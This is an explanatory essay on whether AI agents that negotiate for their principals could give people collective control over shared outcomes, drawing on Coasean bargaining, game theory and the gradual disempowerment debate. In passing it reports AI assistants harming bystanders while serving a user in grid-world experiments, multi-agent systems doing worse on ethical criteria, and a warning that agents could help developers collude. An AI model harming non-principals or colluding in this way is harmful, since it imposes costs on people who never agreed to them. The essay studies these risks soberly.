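# Can AI agents that negotiate for their principals turn individual control into collective control?

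## What is the difference between individual and collective control?

AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks for someone without step-by-step supervision. They write and run code, keep calendars, buy things, and correspond with people and other agents. Suppose every person and organisation had an agent that did what its owner asked. The agents' effects on the world they share could still add up to a result that none of the owners wanted. Some writers, including the AI policy researcher Séb Krier, argue that agents could negotiate with one another so easily, and hold their owners to the resulting deals so reliably, that people could choose the combined result together. To judge that argument, we need to distinguish individual control, which is control over one's own agent, from collective control over what all the agents bring about.

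### What a faithful agent does and does not guarantee

Much of the vocabulary comes from economics. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) uses "principal" for the party that delegates a task and "agent" for the party that takes it on. For AI, the principal is the person or organisation for whom an agent acts, and a bargaining agent is an AI system that negotiates and makes agreements for one principal. Delegation always involves some risk. The principal has to leave the agent some freedom, because an agent that asks permission at every step saves the principal little work, and the agent can do damage with that freedom if its goals differ from the principal's.

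Intent alignment removes this worry. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The definition concerns the system's motive and leaves out its knowledge and skill. In Christiano's example, an assistant that buys apples because it believes H likes them is aligned even if H prefers oranges.

The definition also mentions only H. As Korinek and Balwit point out, H may want something that imposes large costs on other people, and an aligned system will then help to impose them. They give the case of a developer who builds a recommendation system to keep users engaged on a social network, learns that it increases political polarisation, and carries on. The system does what its operator wants, and the harm lands elsewhere. Economists call such an effect an externality: an effect of one party's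 action on others that the acting party does not bear. Korinek and Balwit add two conditions, that the others have not agreed to the effect and that nobody compensates them for it. (Externalities can be good as well, as when a tool for scientific discovery benefits far more people than its developer.)

This can happen without ill will. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how readily it does. They built small simulated grid worlds, each containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes. They trained the assistant only to raise the user's "empowerment", a quantity from information theory that measures how strongly a person's actions are linked to the state of the world some steps later. Someone whose every move leads to the same end state has no empowerment. They then compared the bystander's empowerment under the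 trained assistant with its level under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The bystander had less empowerment under the trained assistant in 27 to 96% of the generated environments, depending on the condition.

The width of that range matters as much as its top end. On identical layouts, the rate varied greatly with the objective the researchers gave the assistant, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm. Results from grid worlds cannot show how often the same thing happens in offices or hospitals. The simulated bystander also follows a fixed script, so it never adapts, complains or makes the user an offer, as it could with its own bargaining agent.

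### Ten households and a noisy machine

The bystander in those experiments had no agent. The harder case is the one where everybody has one.

Suppose ten households share a courtyard, and each has a faithful agent that decides when to run the household's machinery. Running it at night, when power is cheap, is worth 3 to that household, but the noise harms all ten households by 1 each. Each household's outcome therefore depends on how many of its nine neighbours run their machinery at night.

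| Neighbours running machines | Household runs its own | Household does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | −4 |
| 9 | −7 | −9 |

Running the machine leaves a household 2 better off in every row, so the household does not need to guess what its neighbours will do. If each principal tells its agent to do the best it can for the household, all ten machines run, and each household gains 3, loses 10 and ends at −7. If no machines ran, each household would end at 0.

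The problem is that most of the noise from a machine falls on the neighbours. Running one machine for one night brings its owner 3 and does 10 of harm to the courtyard, 1 to the owner and 9 to the neighbours. If one household switches off while the others keep running, the courtyard is 7 better off, but that household is 2 worse off and ends up at −9 while the rest are at −6. The households can therefore end up with a result that none of them chose, even though every agent obeyed its principal.

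A good agent would warn its principal that all the households will regret running their machines, but the warning changes nothing in the courtyard because the principal would still lose 2 by stopping alone. Foresight helps more when the harm comes from ignorance, as with a slow contamination that nobody has noticed and that each household would stop for its own sake. In the courtyard, the machines keep running even if everyone knows all the facts, so the agents have to negotiate with each other to be of use.

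Game theorists have long studied this structure, and *Institutional AI* (2026) describes it in general terms for AI agents. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The social optimum is the set of choices with the highest total payoff. In the games at issue, the two differ because a player can still gain by deviating from the optimum. In the courtyard, the equilibrium is ten machines running, with a total of −70. The optimum is silence, with a total of 0, and a household that deviates from it gains 2. With *n* households, a benefit *b* to the owner and a cost *c* to each household per machine, a household gains by running its machine whenever *b* is greater than *c*, but if all of them do so, everyone is worse off than in silence whenever *b* is less than *n* times *c*. With the numbers above, two households that both ran their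 machines would each gain, three would break even, and four or more would each lose.

The harm can also build up over time. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes AI agents drawing on a shared energy reserve. Each withdrawal meets one agent's current demand and would seem acceptable if inspected alone, but many withdrawals together can deplete the reserve and reduce later service for the group.

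Experiments with groups of AI agents provide limited support for the same conclusion. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reviews several, including one in which multi-agent organisations met business goals more effectively but did worse on ethical criteria. It also acknowledges that none of these studies shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted, so the worse ethical results may have come from misaligned individuals. The courtyard example avoids this doubt only by assuming that its agents are faithful, and because it is invented, it can show that such outcomes are possible but not how common they are.

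### From a courtyard to a society

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a related but much larger claim. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labour and thought to run. If AI systems take over the labour and thought, that need disappears, which also weakens people's deliberate control. Firms and governments that keep humans in the work lose ground to those that do not. The paper concludes that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient to keep humanity in control, since people can keep losing control even while each system meets its local goals.

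This argument rests on mechanisms and historical comparisons, such as with states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. It also goes beyond the courtyard example, where a noisy night leaves the ten households as rich and as well represented as before. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose the income and political weight they might have bargained with.

The same paper nevertheless recommends AI delegates that advocate for people's interests with high fidelity, along with better tools for collective cooperation and bargaining. There is no contradiction in that: faithful agents can be part of a remedy without being the whole of it. (Kulveit was less hopeful later, arguing in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that individuals' agents may struggle to coordinate while a corporation's agents work as one.)

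### Three tests for collective control

Individual control is each principal's ability to decide what its own agent does. Collective control is the ability of the people affected by a combined outcome to choose it together and to change it later. The ten households had full individual control but no collective control.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and requires always specifying who has it and at what level. A household can therefore control its machine without controlling its sleep. The paper adds that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. This fits the courtyard, where no agent took anything over. At the scale of humanity, the paper describes control as the collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine humanity's future. One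 of its examples is the ozone layer. People noticed that it was thinning, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and carried out the ban.

Collective control can be missing in more than one way, so it makes sense to test for joint choice, inclusion and revision separately.

Joint choice means that the affected people can select the combined outcome together, whether or not that outcome is good. Each household could choose whether to run its machine, but none of them could choose a quiet courtyard. A landlord who bans running the machines at night brings everyone to 0 but gives the households no control. If the ten households knowingly voted for the noise, they would end at −7, a foolish choice but one over which they had control. Korinek and Balwit see the same danger in a perfectly altruistic operator who runs an AI system for everyone's good, because the operator becomes a dictator after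 misreading what society wants or once society changes its mind.

Chin and colleagues are less strict on this point. They accept that humanity's goals emerge from the interaction of billions of people, without a parliament setting them. Many good things, such as languages, emerge this way, but so did the −7. The fact that an outcome emerged from everyone's free choices therefore does not show that they controlled it.

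Inclusion means that everyone affected by the outcome counts in the choice. Suppose the ten households fit ducts that carry all the noise into the next courtyard, where ten other households live who have no agents. Each running machine now causes a loss of 1 to each of those neighbours and no loss to the first courtyard. The ten owners agree unanimously to run their machines every night. Each owner gains 3 and each neighbour loses 10, so the total is again −70. The owners chose jointly, but they were only half of the people affected. Korinek and Balwit observe that agreement generally shrinks as a group grows, so including more of the affected people may make joint choice harder.

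Revision means that the people concerned can change the outcome later. Suppose the ten households ban night running for ever, and a new machine then raises the value of a night's running from 3 to 12. Each household would now end at 2 if all of them ran the machine at night, compared with 0 from silence, but the ban prevents this. The need for revision is in some tension with the need for a deal to hold, though perhaps less than it seems, because an agreement can stop any one household from leaving and still let the households rewrite it together. The danger is a joint decision that gives away people's means of making later joint decisions. Kulveit and colleagues fear an effectively irreversible loss of influence, and people could agree to such a loss as well as drift into it.

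### Would an agreement close the gap?

Negotiating agents seem able to give the ten households collective control. The agents draft a contract that bans running the machines at night and takes effect only if all ten households sign. Each household gets −7 without the contract and 0 with it, so it signs. Once the contract is in force, however, any household could gain 2 by running its machine anyway. A promise is therefore not enough, and the households need a binding agreement, one that takes effect even if a party later prefers to break it. If they can also amend it together, and nobody outside the courtyard hears the machines, the arrangement passes all three tests. The definition of an externality allows for this, because it excludes noise that the neighbours have agreed to or accepted payment for.

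If the noise is spread over a million households, one machine still does 10 units of harm in total, but each household bears only a hundred-thousandth of a unit. If everyone runs a machine, everyone still ends at −7. But the incentive to keep quiet is weaker, because a household that does so now gives up almost 3 instead of 2, and no single neighbour can tell the difference. A contract that needs a million signatures fails if one is missing, and a contract that needs fewer lets some households enjoy the quiet without signing. Somebody also has to find all the parties, learn what silence is worth to each of them, and deal with the machines that run anyway. The case for bargaining agents depends on whether they can do for millions of parties what one contract does for ten.

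## What do the proponents of bargaining agents propose?

Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (September 2025) argues that AI agents that negotiate for their principals can turn individual control into collective control. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict by a private deal if bargaining were cheap and easy. It seldom is, because people have to find the other parties, negotiate with them, and monitor and enforce the deal. Economists call the costs of doing this transaction costs. Krier argues that societies hand such conflicts to governments because of these costs, and that the resulting rules are blunt because no official can know what each household wants or how badly. If agents made the costs small enough, people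 could settle many of these conflicts themselves.

He expects a great many specialised agents, including a personal advocate for each person, rather than one all-knowing system that works out the best result for everybody. Such a system would bring back the central planner.

### From preferences to payments

The advocate first has to learn what its principal wants, through long conversations, adjustable settings and experience. In Krier's examples, these preferences are very specific. One person tolerates loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday. Another would share a car if it added less than ten minutes to the journey, or pay slightly more for clean electricity, but only at off-peak hours. Krier accepts that the agent will never understand its principal perfectly. To protect privacy, he suggests cryptographic methods that let an agent use these preferences in a negotiation without disclosing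 the data behind them.

The agent then turns the preferences into prices and broadcasts them. Other agents read the prices and pay, make a counter-offer or change their plans. Agents whose principals want the same thing can bargain as one party. Settlement is automatic as far as possible. An escrow account holds the money until a computer verifies that the other side has done its part, and a party that cheats damages its reputation with every other agent.

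Krier compares the result to a correlated equilibrium in game theory, in which players follow a shared signal and none of them gains by ignoring it. Drivers at a traffic light are the usual example. The comparison fits the courtyard less well, because someone there gains by running a machine whatever the signal is. Cooperation there has to come from the contracts and payments, which he also includes.

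### A truck and a factory

A delivery truck's agent is planning a route that includes a street where a child with asthma lives. The family's agent broadcasts a high price for letting diesel fumes in. The truck's agent works out whether it is cheaper to pay this "clean air fee" to the family and its neighbours or to take another route. If a neighbour in labour has to reach the hospital, the other agents drop their prices to zero or even pay to clear the road, because their principals want her to get there.

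Krier gives no figures, but an invented example shows how a fee can do better than either a ban or free passage. Suppose the detour would cost the truck 6, and each of twenty households puts the harm from one passing truck at 0.2. Their prices add up to 4, so the truck pays 4, drives through and is 2 better off than on the detour. A ban would have wasted that 2. Now suppose one of the households has the child with asthma and asks for 5. The total rises to 8.8, and the truck takes the detour. Without a fee, it would have driven through and done 8.8 of harm to save 6.

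The residents in the example can charge the truck only if the law gives them a right to clean air. If the truck had a right to pass, they would have to pay it to stay away. The truck also cannot pass only some of the twenty households, so somebody has to add up their prices even in this simple case. And the truck's agent cannot tell whether a household that asks for 5 really has a sick child.

The second case involves many people who each lose a little. A factory plans to increase its emissions, which will affect 10,000 residents. If each expects to lose 300 (again an invented figure), the total harm is 3 million, but nobody hires a lawyer over 300, and organising the neighbours could easily cost more than any one of them stands to gain. In Krier's version, the residents' agents form a coalition in a nanosecond and name a single, non-negotiable price for accepting the pollution. The factory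 pays it or gives up the plan. Krier calls the coalition a "digital union" and has poor residents particularly in mind. He writes that a multinational polluter is more likely to get away with an eyesore in a Brazilian favela than in the Hamptons, even where the true social cost is higher.

Agents work fast enough to organise the residents, but the coalition can hold its price only while its members stay together. The factory can make separate offers to members who would accept 100, and some residents may refuse at any price. Krier does propose a voluntary bargaining club and a fee on high claims to deal with residents who demand an absurd sum.

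Krier also expects terms such as noise limits, the use of kerb space and peak electricity rates to change as new bids arrive, whereas today people may wait years for a council vote. This part of the proposal is the most relevant to the test of revision. But nobody would invest if property rights were always open to renegotiation, so Krier expects people to agree to leave some rules fixed.

### What stays with the state

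The essay is hostile to planners but keeps a substantial role for government. The law sets the outer limit on what an agent may do for its principal, so no agent may help with fraud or hire a killer. Within the law, the company that provides the agent can add its own terms, and a user who dislikes them can go to a competitor. The agent follows its principal's wishes only within these legal and company limits.

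Krier would also keep the courts, so that if the truck's agent agrees to the fee and the company then refuses to pay, a neutral court can make it pay. The state has to settle who holds which right before bargaining starts. Krier would begin with the rights that centuries of case law have produced and leave changes to democratic politics. He would decide some community questions by equal votes instead of by payment.

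Krier's largest concession concerns catastrophic risks. He admits that the agents can do little about a person who wants to release a pathogen, because such a person is not looking for a deal. The state has to forbid acts whose possible harm is too great for anyone to price. He therefore proposes that government guarantee the framework while agents handle everyday trade-offs such as fumes, noise and blocked views. This makes the proposal more believable but also more modest, because the residents' control over their street depends partly on their control over the state that defines and enforces their rights.

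### Cheaper bargaining in ordinary markets

Krier argues from imagined cases. *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), a chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and other economists for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, considers more cautiously how agents would affect digital markets. It lists the activities that make up transaction costs (learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance) and notes that agents could perform all of them at very low marginal cost.

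Bargaining would also change. In standard models, people want to finish a negotiation quickly because their time is scarce. An agent is limited by computing power instead, so it can begin early, negotiate with many parties at once and carry on for months. The chapter's example is an agent that starts haggling in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027.

Shahidi and colleagues expect the largest change from market designs that work in theory but are too demanding for people to use. One is the deferred acceptance algorithm of 1962. Each job seeker applies to her favourite employer. Each employer provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice, until no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply. At the end, no job seeker and employer would both prefer each other to their matches, and job seekers gain nothing by lying about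 their preferences. But participants must rank their alternatives, and hardly anyone can rank thousands of employers. An agent might produce the ranking from a paragraph about its principal's tastes and a record of past choices.

Agents could also make some delicate questions safe to ask. A job seeker may avoid asking about maternity leave because asking might count against her. If both sides commit their agents in advance to ask every legally permitted question, asking no longer reveals anything about her.

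Even a faithful agent can get its principal's preferences wrong. According to Shahidi and colleagues, this can happen because the principal cannot state everything she wants, or because the agent misreads what she does state. They expect more trouble where preferences have many dimensions. A person selling a house mostly cares about price and speed, whereas a buyer cares about schools, commuting, safety, size and much else. An agent may fairly easily learn what an hour's quiet is worth to its principal. The character of a neighbourhood, which Krier also wants agents to price, seems harder because, as with the house buyer, the preferences involved have many dimensions.

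The chapter also warns that one person can use agents to create many false identities, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. A factory owner who receives a demand from 10,000 residents will want to know that they exist, so the coalition needs some proof of identity before it can bargain.

### Congestion and hidden prices

When sending a message takes no effort, people send too many. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications, where AI lets each applicant send tailored cover letters with almost no effort. The volume overwhelms employers and makes it harder to pick the right candidate. Easier communication can therefore create a new externality, because each applicant gains by sending one more letter but the employer has to read it.

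The likely remedy is to restore some of the cost. The chapter mentions charging people for each social media post, and a service from the internet company Cloudflare that lets websites charge AI agents for reading their pages. Effort can also show how much someone cares, since a person who takes trouble over a job application probably wants the job. Krier's plan to eliminate transaction costs would remove that information unless the agents found another way to convey it.

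Firms can also resist better-informed customers. Shahidi and colleagues expect some to make their prices harder to compare, which economists call price obfuscation. Many economists once predicted that easy searching on the internet would make prices for the same goods converge, but this largely did not happen. Agents may meet similar resistance. Agents may also withhold information, because a seller who learns exactly how much a customer wants something can charge that customer more. This is a problem for the broadcast prices in the truck case, because a family whose agent announces the lowest fee it would accept is unlikely to receive a higher one.

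The chapter treats the overall effect on welfare as an empirical question. It mainly covers buyers, sellers, workers and employers, who already have a reason to deal with each other. The people on the truck's route are bystanders, so results about better shopping or hiring apply only partly to them.

In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, his published comment on the chapter, the economist David Rothschild is more concerned with who controls the channels between agents. He expects consumers to end up with their own assistants that deal directly with the agents of businesses. But the large platforms can prevent this by restricting which agents may talk to each other. Transaction costs would then persist, even though communication between agents had become nearly free to provide, because the platforms would profit from them by keeping customers locked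 in and taking a disproportionate share of the gains.

Rothschild also argues that agents should be compared with what people would have managed alone, not with an all-knowing ideal, because people often do not know what they want. He distinguishes agents that help with a search from agents that complete the transaction, where mistakes about the principal's wishes are much more serious. Bargaining agents that bind their principals are of the second, riskier kind. He also sees large gains in high-volume deals worth less than a cent each, which would never be worth a person's attention. Many of Krier's payments for fumes and noise would be of this kind.

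### Plans to build the tools

Obadia (2026) sets out the thesis of *Scaling Trust*, a programme of the UK's publicly funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). He describes a world of many agents that hold their principals' private information, represent them faithfully and can "cheaply mobilise, negotiate, and verify" on their behalf, in both physical and digital settings. The thesis shows that a funder takes the idea seriously. But this vision is close to Krier's, and Krier thanks Obadia for comments on his essay, so the thesis adds little independent support.

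*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the mechanism in more detail. In its design for automated negotiation, each principal's delegate talks to a neutral mediator run by a trusted third party. The mediator can hear what each side would really accept without telling the other, and it searches for deals that both would welcome. The delegates then bring a proposal back to their principals and explain the trade-offs and how hard it would be to get more. With such a mediator, the family on the truck's route would not have to announce its lowest price.

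Forethought acknowledges that impossibility theorems imply parties will sometimes do better by misrepresenting their position to the mediator, unless the mediator gives up many good deals. The designers can only hope to make lying rarely worthwhile, or to make it hard for parties to tell when it would be.

Forethought sketches an automated arbitrator for disputes. It would read the contract, confirm its interpretation with the parties, collect records and testimony, give a reasoned judgement and release the money from escrow. A party could pay a small fee for a second look or a larger one for a human auditor, and could ultimately go to court. Other tools would find people who ought to be dealing with each other, or monitor a deal without exposing confidential information. Forethought acknowledges that high-stakes negotiation needs a level of security that nobody can provide today, and that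 current systems cannot handle conflicting digital evidence about physical events.

They also warn that easy, confidential bargaining would help companies fix prices, AI developers collude against everyone else, and people plot coups. Forethought still expects the benefits to outweigh the harm for some versions of the technology, partly because the rest of society could use it to organise against such groups.

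### Would people simply ask for advice?

Another, much simpler argument for optimism comes from the debate over the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. It holds that people with faithful and capable AI systems will ask them where things are heading and change course if they dislike the answer. For example, a shareholder who learns that a new management structure would leave her with no influence can vote against it for purely selfish reasons.

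David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, takes the point seriously. He credits Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and others with the view that agents aligned to one person or organisation will at some point start working on the problem for their principals. Greenblatt also recommends AI delegates as one of the best approaches, according to a footnote in Kulveit's *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*.

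Advice is most useful when the recipient can act on it alone, or when a group already has a working procedure for joint decisions, as shareholders do. In the courtyard, where a warning alone changed nothing, the best advice would be to negotiate, so the argument from advice would again become the argument about bargaining.

Duvenaud makes a similar reply in the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He writes that even fully aligned personal representatives will not necessarily solve important collective action problems in people's favour. He is not certain, and says his view depends on the empirical question of whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. His example is an arms race between neighbouring states that each have an extremely capable AI diplomat. The diplomats might find a settlement, but they might also race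 to commit to threats first, or the less sophisticated side might refuse a complicated power-sharing deal for fear of losing its power later.

He also argues that better negotiation does not save a party that has less and less to offer. He compares people to monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Human advocates sincerely represent the monkeys, but the monkeys produce little of what the city values, so others outbid them for the land until they have to sell.

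### The argument in six premises

Put together, the case for bargaining agents runs as follows.

1. Bargaining becomes cheap. Finding the other parties, reaching terms with them and checking compliance cost less than a deal is worth.
2. The parties agree. Nobody whose consent the deal needs blocks it.
3. They join. Enough of the people who cause the problem sign up, instead of staying outside and enjoying the restraint of the others.
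4. The deal binds. Each party keeps to the terms even if it later prefers to break them, though the parties can still change the terms together.
5. Bargaining power is tolerably equal. No party is so desperate, or so badly represented, that it has to accept whatever the others offer.
6. The people affected by the outcome take part in the negotiation.

Therefore, the people affected have collective control of the outcome.

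The premises are meant to be sufficient together for a good outcome, but not all of them are necessary, since a government, like the landlord in the courtyard, might impose one. Several are also matters of degree. A deal on traffic fumes can work even if a few drivers never sign, but a ban on some extremely dangerous activity may fail if even one person doesn't sign.

The proposals support the first premise most, and even there the evidence is largely reasoning about what agents could do. Lower costs help with some of the other premises, because a cheap agent can find people nobody would otherwise have consulted, and cheap monitoring makes cheating easier to detect. But an agent that can negotiate at almost no cost can also refuse, or hold out for months, at almost no cost. A faithful agent has reason to do so if its principal would gain.

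## What does the Coase theorem show about cheap bargaining?

The case for bargaining agents assumes that bargaining becomes cheap. The Coase theorem concerns the extreme case in which it costs nothing. Suppose also that the law settles who holds which right, the parties know each other's gains and losses, and a court will enforce any agreement they reach. According to the theorem, they will then reach an efficient outcome, whoever holds the right at the start, meaning that no available change would make one party better off without making another worse off. If the parties can pay each other freely, their combined gain is then as large as possible.

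The idea comes from *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960), but Coase did not set out to prove a theorem. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) reports that his colleague George Stigler named the result in a 1966 textbook. Coase used the fiction of costless bargaining to show economists who wanted to tax or restrict harmful activities that their own frictionless models made such measures unnecessary. He spent about two-thirds of the article on what happens when bargaining is costly. Economists have since produced dozens of versions of the theorem, some of which contradict others, and have never agreed on a formal proof.

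### A factory and its neighbour

Coase calls the problem of factory smoke reciprocal, because the smoke harms the people next door and a ban on it would harm the factory. He thinks the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm.

Suppose a factory values night work at 100 and its only neighbour values the sleep she would lose at 60. If the neighbour has a right to quiet, the factory must buy her consent. She will accept anything above 60 and the factory will pay anything below 100, so they might agree on 80, and the work goes ahead. If the factory has a right to make noise, she would pay at most 60 for silence and the factory would want at least 100, so the work goes ahead without a payment.

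If the harm rises to 140, a neighbour with a right to quiet turns down the factory's best offer of 100, while one without that right pays the factory between 100 and 140 to stop.

| Harm | Who holds the right | Night work | Payment | Factory ends at | Neighbour ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Neighbour | Goes ahead | Factory pays 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 60 | Factory | Goes ahead | None | 100 | −60 |
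| 140 | Neighbour | Stops | None | 0 | 0 |
| 140 | Factory | Stops | Neighbour pays 120 | 120 | −120 |

The work goes ahead exactly when it is worth more than the harm it does, regardless of the default entitlement (the legal right that holds before bargaining starts). But the entitlement affects the neighbour, who is 80 better off with the right to quiet in the first case and 120 better off in the second.

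Coase's example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. A third steer would destroy another $3 of crops. If the rancher is liable for the damage, he pays the farmer $3 if he keeps the steer. If he is not liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to get rid of it, and he gives up that money by keeping it. Either way, the steer costs him $3, so he keeps it only if it brings in more.

People who bargain can also find solutions that a simple rule would not produce. Suppose the farmer earns $2 a year from a tract of land on which the cattle do $3 of damage. A rancher who is liable for the damage would rather pay the farmer between $2 and $3 to leave the land unplanted, and both would gain. Under a rule that only made the rancher pay for ruined crops, the farmer would keep planting them. This is a good argument for Krier's proposal, because agents that know what their principals care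 about might find many such trades.

### Does it matter who starts with the right?

The factory example combines two claims that economists now distinguish. The efficiency claim is that the parties reach an efficient outcome under any default entitlement, and the invariance claim is that they reach the same outcome whichever default applies. In Medema's preferred version of the theorem, efficiency requires only rational parties and costless transactions. Invariance also requires that moving money between the parties does not change how much of the disputed activity is efficient, and that lack of wealth does not limit what anyone can bid.

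Real people often don't meet the wealth condition. Suppose the night work does 140 of harm but the neighbour has only 50 in the bank. If she has the right to quiet, she refuses the factory's offer of 100 and the nights are silent. If the factory has the right to make noise, she cannot raise the 100 it wants, and it works every night. No further deal is available in either case, so both outcomes count as efficient. But in the noisy one, she bears 140 of harm so that the factory can gain 100.

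Krier accepts this objection. His example is a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs the cash now. He also mentions the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more for giving up a right than they would pay to acquire it. Suppose a neighbour would pay 80 for quiet nights but would want 130 to give them up, and a factory values making noise at 100. Neither could buy the right from the other, so whoever the law gives it to would keep it. Krier leaves open whether agents should correct the gap between her two figures as a bias or reproduce it. The choice is awkward for a faithful agent because its principal may sincerely hold both.

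Krier therefore calls the default entitlement "a normative, collective choice" and leaves it to case law and democratic politics. Agents can make the choice explicit and easy to renegotiate, but they cannot settle it by bargaining, because bargaining needs a default entitlement to start from.

In the courtyard with the ten noisy machines, the default entitlement could even make bargaining unnecessary. The households needed a contract because each was free to make noise. If every household has a right to quiet instead, anyone who wants to run a machine must pay each of her nine neighbours 1 in compensation. Running it brings her only 2 after her own share of the noise, which is less than the 9 she would owe, so the courtyard stays quiet without a contract. Coase argues more generally that when deals are costly, some assignments of rights produce more value than others, and the parties may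 never be able to bargain their way from a bad one to a good one.

### Three firms that cannot settle

With three parties, the efficiency claim can also fail, even if bargaining is free and everyone knows all the figures. The economists Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen showed this in 1981 with two polluting factories, A and B, and a laundry, C, whose costs rise with the factories' smoke. Operating separately, A earns $3,000, B earns $8,000 and C earns $24,000. Any two can raise their joint profit by $4,000 by making a deal. The best outcome is for C to pay both factories to close, which raises total profit by $5,000, to $40,000.

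If the factories have a right to pollute, the three firms cannot divide that $5,000 in a way that keeps them together. Any two firms could leave and gain $4,000 between them, so each pair must receive at least $4,000 of the gain to stay. The three pairs' minimums add up to $12,000, but this counts each firm twice, so satisfying every pair would take at least $6,000, which is more than the $5,000 available.

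Game theorists call an agreement that includes every party a grand coalition. The core is the set of ways to divide its proceeds that no group of members can improve on by leaving to make its own deal. Here the core is empty. Aivazian and Callen consider a division that gives A $4,750, B $9,750 and C $25,500. B and C get $35,250 between them but could earn $36,000 as a pair, so they drop A. A is now back at $3,000 and can tempt B away with a better offer. C, left alone, then approaches A, and the bargaining never ends.

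The result depends on the default entitlement. *The empty core in the Coase theorem* (Guzzini and Palestrini, 2009) explains that the problem disappears if the factories are liable for the smoke. The factories can earn $15,000 together, which is too little to compensate the laundry for the $16,000 that the smoke costs it. They therefore close, and no group of firms can do better by making another deal. A stable agreement exists only when the factories are liable, even though bargaining is free under either entitlement.

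*The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core* accepts the arithmetic but doubts that firms would behave this way. Coase calculated what they would earn if they kept switching partners and split each new gain equally. Their average profits settle at about $4,333 for A, $9,333 for B and $25,333 for C. All three would earn more under the three-way division above, and they could work this out themselves, so they would put penalties in the contract. In his example, a factory that reopens pays C $10,000 per period, and C pays $20,000 to either factory that it leaves out of a new deal. With these penalties, no pair would gain by leaving.

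The penalties bind the firms only after they sign, and until then any pair can do better by signing without the third. But a binding contract between two firms may still lead to a three-way deal. Suppose B and C sign first, and neither can leave without the other's consent. Total profits are now $39,000, so all three firms can gain by replacing the contract with a three-way deal worth $40,000. A starts that negotiation from $3,000, though, and will probably do worse than if it had signed first. Guzzini and Palestrini report a result by the economist Peter Bernholz that binding contracts of this kind end the cycle, but in their own model nothing guarantees that the firms reach the three-way agreement.

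The three firms' agreement is unstable partly because bargaining is free. Suppose a notary charges $3,000 for every agreement, whether two firms sign it or three. A pair that leaves would then gain only $1,000, while all three firms together would gain $2,000. If the three share this equally, each gets about $667 and every pair has about $1,333, so no firm or pair gains by leaving. After paying the notary, the firms have $37,000, which is more than the $35,000 they earn without any agreement but less than the $39,000 that Coase calculated for constant switching.

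*Transaction Costs can Encourage Coasean Bargaining* (Robson 2012) also shows that free bargaining is not always best. Much depends on which costs fall. Aivazian and Callen replied to Coase in 2003 with a model in which the cost of an agreement rises steeply with the number of parties. Such costs are highest for the grand coalition and make an empty core more likely. Agents that mainly lowered the cost of large agreements would therefore help, while agents that mainly made defection by pairs cheaper could do harm. Guzzini and Palestrini add that a firm with a record of broken deals may pay more for its next deal, and that the three-way agreement becomes stable if this cost is high enough. Krier's reputation system could have that effect.

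Not every group faces an empty core. If nine of the ten courtyard households left the agreement to make their own, and the tenth went back to running its machine, each of the nine would end up at −1 instead of 0. Smaller groups would do even worse. Whether the ten-household agreement is stable depends on what the outsiders do, and a household might prefer to be the outsider if the others didn't run their machines.

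### When side payments backfire

Aivazian and Callen's firms keep abandoning one deal for another. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, describe a failure that can occur even with just two parties who never break a contract. Before the players act, each can make offers of the form "if we do this, I will pay you that". The offers are free and public, a court enforces them, and each player knows what every outcome is worth to the others.

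In one of their examples, two people, whom I will call Ann and Ben, can each contribute one unit of something they both use, at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each person and the second is worth 3. If both contribute, each gains 2. If only one contributes, that person loses 1 and the other gains 4. If neither contributes, both get 0. Without side payments, neither contributes, because each is better off not contributing, whatever the other does.

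If Ann and Ben each offer the other a side payment of slightly more than 2 for contributing, both contribute and both end at 2. But Ann can do better with a different offer. She promises to return anything Ben pays her, which cancels his offer, and to pay him slightly more than 1 if he contributes and she does not. Whatever Ben does, her best choice is now to hold back, and Ben then does slightly better by contributing. Ann receives 4, pays Ben slightly more than 1 and ends at nearly 3, while the total falls from 4 to 3.

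Ben could do the same to Ann. Each can secure nearly 3 whatever the other offers, but even the best outcome is worth only 4 in total, so no set of offers that leads both to contribute is stable. Jackson and Wilkie attribute this to players writing contracts that change the game to their own advantage, which need not be the group's.

Side payments can even worsen the outcome of a game that would have gone well without them. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives the example of two drivers heading towards each other. The best outcome is for the first driver to swerve and the second to go straight, which gives her 1 and him 2. If they do the reverse, she gets 2 and he gets 0. The first driver promises to pay the second 20 if she swerves and he goes straight. Swerving is now so expensive for her that she will certainly go straight, so he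 has to swerve. She never has to pay the 20, and compared with the best outcome, she gains 1 and he loses 2.

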